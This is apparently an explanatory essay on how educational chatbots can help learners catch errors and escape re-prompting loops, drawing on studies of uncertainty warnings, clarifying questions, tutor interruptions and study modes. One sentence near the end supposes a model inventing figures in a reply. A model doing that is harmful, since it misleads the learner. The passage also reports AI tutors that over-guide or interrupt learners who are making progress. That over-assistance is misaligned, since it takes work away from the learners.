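In the 2025 study of a statistics chatbot, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a planted error. Li and colleagues then tested two possible remedies in a 2026 quasi-experiment with science and mathematics learners: a chatbot that wrote shorter replies and one that always expressed uncertainty.

Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy. This makes sense, because a learner can often spot faulty reasoning from the reply alone. If a chatbot writes "three students have marks, so divide the total by four", she can see the mismatch without knowing any statistics, but she is less likely to see it if 300 words of explanation separate the two numbers. Length matters less when the error is a false fact. A short reply that wrongly defines a p-value may be as convincing as a long one, and the learner needs another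 source to discover the error. Li and colleagues found that shorter replies did not make learners use other sources more. A short reply can also hide a fault by leaving out a relevant detail, such as how the program treats absences.

The chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer of its wrong answers, but its effects on learning were mixed. A warning on every reply cannot tell a learner which reply is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a reply is wrong, given that it carries a warning, is:

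P(wrong | warning) = P(warning | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(warning)

If every reply carries a warning, P(warning | wrong) and P(warning) are both 1, so by Bayes' rule P(wrong | warning) equals P(wrong), the learner's estimate without any warning. Suppose 10 of 100 replies are wrong. If all 100 carried a warning, she would have to check every one to find the errors. If the warning appeared on only eight of the wrong replies and nine of the right ones, she could check those 17 and find eight errors, leaving two among the other 83.

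A constant warning can still make a learner more cautious about every reply, which probably explains both of Li and colleagues' results. If she rejects a fifth of all replies at random, she avoids two wrong ones and loses 18 right ones. Li and colleagues conclude that chatbots need more credible signals of uncertainty and learners need a way to stay engaged with the material when they stop using the chatbot.

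A selective warning is harder to produce because it requires the model to be less certain when it is wrong. One way to estimate certainty is to ask the model the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. This fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because it then looks entirely certain. GPT-5.1 did this on two of Deutsch and Oca's mechanics questions.

When a request leaves something out, the model can state the assumption it made, for example "I counted the absent student as zero", without having to estimate its certainty. This is more useful than "I may be wrong" because it is specific to this answer and the learner can check it against her handout. It only helps if she reads it, and the important assumption would be hard to find in a list of 15.

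### Clarifying questions

A model can also ask about the gap before it answers. If the model asks our learner "Should an absent student count as zero or be left out?", she can answer or realise that she has to look it up. Answering such a question is easier than thinking of it. Because the model asks before it writes any code, no wrong guess enters the conversation history.

Developers have begun to build such questions into their products, but people may examine an answer less carefully after they have helped to shape it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 adults recruited online. Each participant made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with a chatbot's help. A written brief listed three requirements for each decision. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the others received a recommendation straight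 away.

Two of the three recommendations broke one of the requirements. For example, a participant who needed the lock installed within a week might get a plan that took two weeks. The researchers had prepared all the replies in advance, so the questions affected which preferences a reply followed but not how many faults it contained.

| Measure | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
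| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the fault in a faulty reply | 38% | 30% |
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Three of the four differences were statistically significant, but the difference in how often participants named the fault was not. Participants who had answered questions also felt less need to double-check, although they did not report more trust in the chatbot.

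Participants who answered the chatbot's questions named the fault in 23% of cases when it concerned a topic the chatbot had asked about, and in 37% when it did not. Participants who had answered no questions named it in 38% of cases, almost the same as the 37%, so the loss of attention seems to have been concentrated on the topics discussed. In the lock example, the chatbot might ask whether the participant wanted to install the lock herself. The plan respected her choice but missed her deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest two explanations, which their experiment cannot separate: a topic may feel settled once someone has answered a question about it, or a paragraph that follows the reader's own choice may look carefully considered.

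Vague suspicion did little to stop participants from accepting faulty paragraphs. At the end, the researchers explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had only suspected a problem had accepted the faulty paragraph 90% of the time, compared with 92% for those who had noticed nothing and 24% for those who had noticed the specific fault. Some of the suspicion may be hindsight, but these participants resemble a beginner who senses that an answer is wrong but can't identify the fault.

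The same thing could happen with the averaging program. Suppose the learner also asked for the program to print the names of absent students. The model asks how to treat absences, she replies "leave them out", and the program leaves absent students out of both the average and the printed list. She sees 75, recognises that it follows her instruction, and accepts the program.

Clarifying questions may still be worthwhile, because the experiment held the number of faults constant, but a good question should reduce it. If people accept 39% of faulty replies without questions and 52% with them, the questions must prevent a quarter of the faults to keep the number of accepted faulty replies from rising (0.39 / 0.52 = 0.75). When the main fault is a missing rule about absences, one question could prevent it in nearly all cases. The questions also led people to accept more correct replies, which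 would save some unnecessary re-prompting.

These participants were choosing products and restaurants rather than learning, and they had no tests. A student whose program fails a test will know that something is wrong even if the topic feels settled, but her tests may not cover the printed list. Zheng and colleagues propose, but did not test, following the answer with a second question that asks the user to compare a specific part of the answer with her requirements.

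The number of questions a chatbot asks at once matters too. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao et al., 2026) analysed 900 conversations between users, mostly students, and 35 chatbots that college educators had set up for them. In 21% of the conversations, the chatbot asked several questions at once and the user answered at most one. A question about absences could easily go unanswered if the chatbot also asked about rounding, file formats and the Python version.

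### A different approach after repeated failures

After two or three failed repairs, another fix will probably lack the same information as the earlier ones. The model can instead ask the learner what result she expected and what she saw, then help her narrow down the fault. With the averaging program, it could confirm that the total is right and ask her whether four is the right number to divide by. She then does part of the diagnosis herself and supplies the rule that the model lacked.

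*When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) compares what students do after different kinds of reply. It uses StudyChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and 203 students in an advanced undergraduate course on artificial intelligence at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Another model, Gemma 4, labelled 16,851 replies by type, and also labelled the student's apparent state before each reply and the student's next message. Its labels matched those of human coders on 82% of a small sample.

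The table lists some of the differences Abrar and colleagues report. The last two columns compare replies that took the form in the second column with those that did not.

| Student's situation | Form of reply | Student's next message | With this form | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very confused, any request | Direct answer, little explanation | Repeated the same problem | 10.3% | 5.3% |
| Very confused, debugging | Direct answer, little explanation | Problem still unresolved | 15.0% | 8.3% |
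| Demanding request for code | Step-by-step guidance | Less confused | 24.8% | 15.6% |
| Demanding request of any kind | Partial hint | Less confused | 28.6% | 19.8% |

The first row fits the idea that a confused student who receives only an answer often has to ask again. But ChatGPT's replies were not randomly assigned, since they depended on what students asked. A student who demands the answer will tend to get it, and may also be more likely to repeat a request. Abrar and colleagues also made many comparisons and report only some of the significant ones, which probably makes the differences look larger than they are.

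Their overall figures show that such correlations can be misleading. Replies that diagnosed a bug had the highest rate of unresolved problems, at 11.6%, while replies that checked a student's work had the lowest, at 1.4%. Students get a diagnosis when their code is broken and ask for a check when they think they have finished, so the difference does not show that they are better off without a diagnosis.

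The measure may also make direct answers look worse than they are, because it leaves out replies after which the student wrote nothing more. Suppose 100 students receive a direct answer, 60 solve the problem and leave, and six of the remaining 40 repeat their question. The study would record a repeat rate of 15%, although only 6% of all the students repeated their question. However, some students who stop writing may have given up, and their logs would look the same as those of students who solved the problem.

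In *Unpacking Vibe Coding*, Rinja, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) compared the quarter of students with the highest grades to the quarter with the lowest. They used the spring 2025 conversations from the same collection, in which 110 students consulted a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini. Because both studies draw on the same conversations, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Weaker students more often delegated a task, received a finished solution and delegated again. This pattern made up 10.7% of their three-message sequences, compared with 8.8% for stronger students. Stronger students more often asked a question, received an explanation and asked another question (5.6% compared with 3.6%). These differences are small, as was the gap in average grades (96% for stronger students and 86% for weaker ones). When Rinja and colleagues analysed all 110 students, neither the type of request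 nor the role the chatbot took significantly predicted grades. Two narrower measures did predict them, with higher grades among students who received more explanations and lower grades among those who pasted in more of the assignment text.

Students who already understand the material may find it easier to ask good questions, so better prompts could be a result of doing well in the course as well as a cause of it. The grades also included assignments on which students had used the chatbot, and on some of those they were told to delegate work to it.

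Rinja and colleagues propose that a chatbot should change its role after a student delegates work to it several times in a row. It could ask to see the student's attempt or her plan for solving the problem, or it could give a hint. Their results suggest that some students would resist. After a reply that explained instead of solving, weaker students were more likely than stronger ones to go straight back to delegating. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) raise the same difficulty in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*. Benchmarks reward AI tutors for guiding students through graduated steps, which assumes that students will follow. They therefore measured both how much guidance the chatbot offered and how far students took it up, in 9,490 chats.

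A learner who answers each guiding question with "just fix it" is still in a loop, and she no longer gets any code. The chatbot can also cause the repetition. Liu and colleagues found too much guidance in 5.7% of the *EduWild* conversations with chatbots, or about 51, such as a series of hints about a definition that the student only needed to look up. In 34 of these, the chatbot also repeated the same question or explanation without progress. Their list of failures includes a chatbot that responds to "I still don't get it" by repeating the explanation it has just given.

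Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment, which provides better evidence that instructions can change this behaviour. They randomly assigned 200 American college students to use one of ten chatbots, either in its original form or with added instructions to follow the teacher's plan, ask for one thing at a time, keep explanations manageable and admit when it lacked evidence. With the instructions, the share of conversations in which the chatbot repeated itself without progress fell from 17.8% to 2.8%, and the share in which it gave too much guidance fell from 17.5% to 0.8%.

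However, the share of conversations in which the chatbot gave away the answer too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. With 100 people in each group, the difference is about four conversations and could be due to chance, but Liu and colleagues see it as a sign that limits on questions make a chatbot more likely to give answers. The students were playing a role from a short description instead of doing their own coursework, another model (GPT-5.6 Sol) judged the conversations, and nobody measured learning. The experiment also changed the instructions from the start, so it did not test a change of approach after failure. To test that, researchers would have to let learners fail two or three times and then randomly decide which of them get a different kind of help.

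### The cost of stepping in too early

If a chatbot changes its approach whenever a conversation looks like a loop, it will also interrupt people who are making progress. The detection rules described earlier would flag the learner who asks "Why is it four?" just as she is about to find the fault.

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain et al., 2026) measured how soon models step in when they can choose the timing. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played a student working through 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. Each of four stronger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, acted as the teacher. The teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a message, after which the student carried on.

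The teachers interrupted in 90% of cases, on average after 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98% of the problems the student would have solved alone. Of all interruptions, 25.5% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% did the reverse, a net gain of 20 percentage points.

In a second condition, the teachers saw the complete reasoning and knew whether the final answer was right before they decided whether to interrupt. They interrupted in 54% of cases, and almost never when the student was right. The net gain per interruption rose to 30 points, and only 1.2% of interruptions did harm. Part of this improvement is automatic, because teachers who step in only after wrong answers have more answers to correct and few right ones to spoil. Overall, the informed teachers achieved almost the same result with 40% fewer interruptions. Per 100 problems, 54 informed interruptions at a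 net gain of 30 points each produce 16 more correct answers, and 90 early ones at 20 points each produce 18.

This gives tool designers a reason to wait for a failed test, which signals to the model that the answer is wrong, but doesn't establish how many failures to wait for.

Teo and colleagues also asked 50 people to play the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers. When they saw the reasoning bit by bit, people stepped in less often than the models (74% compared with 94%) and much later (after 74% of the reasoning, compared with 24%). Their messages revealed the full solution in 5.4% of cases, compared with 14.2% for the models. People sometimes confirmed that a line of reasoning was sound, which the models never did. This can help a learner who is stuck, because someone who knows that the total of 225 is correct can look for the mistake elsewhere.

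The interruptions did not reliably help the simulated student with new problems that required the same skill. This is weak evidence about human learning, because the student was a model that received the earlier episode as text and doesn't get bored, lose confidence or resent an interruption. In code debugging, the student did better when it had to answer immediately after the message than when it could reason further, which suggests that many messages gave away the solution.

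### Admitting failure and suggesting a person

A model can also report that it has failed and suggest where to look next. A study mode, in which a chatbot guides a learner instead of simply answering, is the obvious place to build this in. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced one for ChatGPT that July. At launch it consisted of custom system instructions, which OpenAI accepted would cause some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes. Students could switch it off mid-conversation, so a frustrated learner could return to asking for the answer.

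OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, describes features that could help a learner stuck in a loop of re-prompting. Study mode may respond with questions about what she already knows, where she got stuck or which step she would try next. OpenAI also advises learners to upload material such as a worksheet. If the worksheet contains the rule about absences, uploading it would give the model that rule. Schools with certain accounts can require study mode for ordinary conversations.

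The page offers only general advice about failure. OpenAI warns that study mode can make mistakes, tells learners to double-check important information, and says that study mode does not replace a teacher. These statements apply to every conversation, so they have the same weakness as a constant warning. The page lists no feature that counts failed attempts, suggests asking a teacher after several, or passes the conversation on.

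Trials of AI tutors have also not isolated the effect of a model telling learners to ask someone else. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British secondary schools that randomly assigned students to prewritten hints or a one-to-one tutoring chat. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone, where 48 mathematics classrooms either used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or continued with standard teaching. These comparisons can show whether a tutoring system helps overall, but not whether such referrals help.

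The closest evidence is the escalation button in the Michigan course. However, a fixed rule in the software, rather than the model's judgement, determined when to offer an instructor, and there was no comparison group without the button. Liu and colleagues recommend that educational chatbots give learners a way to reach a human, but their additional instructions did not include one.

A referral would probably work better if it gave the learner something specific to ask. A model that has located the gap in her request can write the question for her. After three programs that all returned 56.25, a reply might read:

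> My last three versions all returned 56.25, so I'm going to stop rewriting the code until we know why. The program correctly adds the marks to get 225, but then divides by 4. What number would you divide by? If that depends on how your course treats absences, the assignment sheet may explain the rule. If it doesn't, you could ask your teacher, "Does an absent student count as zero, or do we leave them out of the average?"

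This reply confirms the part that works and asks the learner for one thing. It doesn't tell her why the program divides by four, so she still has something to work out, but with little room for error. The teacher could answer the suggested question in one sentence without reading any code. This helps because an instructor who has to diagnose a fault from a written request may misdiagnose it, as instructors in the Michigan course often did.

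The model can write such a reply only if it has the program's output. If the learner has typed only "still wrong" and the model has no test result, it would have to run the code itself or ask her for the output. If it made up the 225 or the four, she would look in the wrong place with more confidence than before.

She might also find the reply irritating, especially just before a deadline, and open another chat that gives her code at once. The model could instead offer two versions of the program, one that leaves out absent students and returns 75 and one that counts them as zero and returns 56.25, and ask which result matches the assignment. This would end the re-prompting faster. She would get less practice at diagnosis, but she would still learn that the results differ because of a rule she had not stated.
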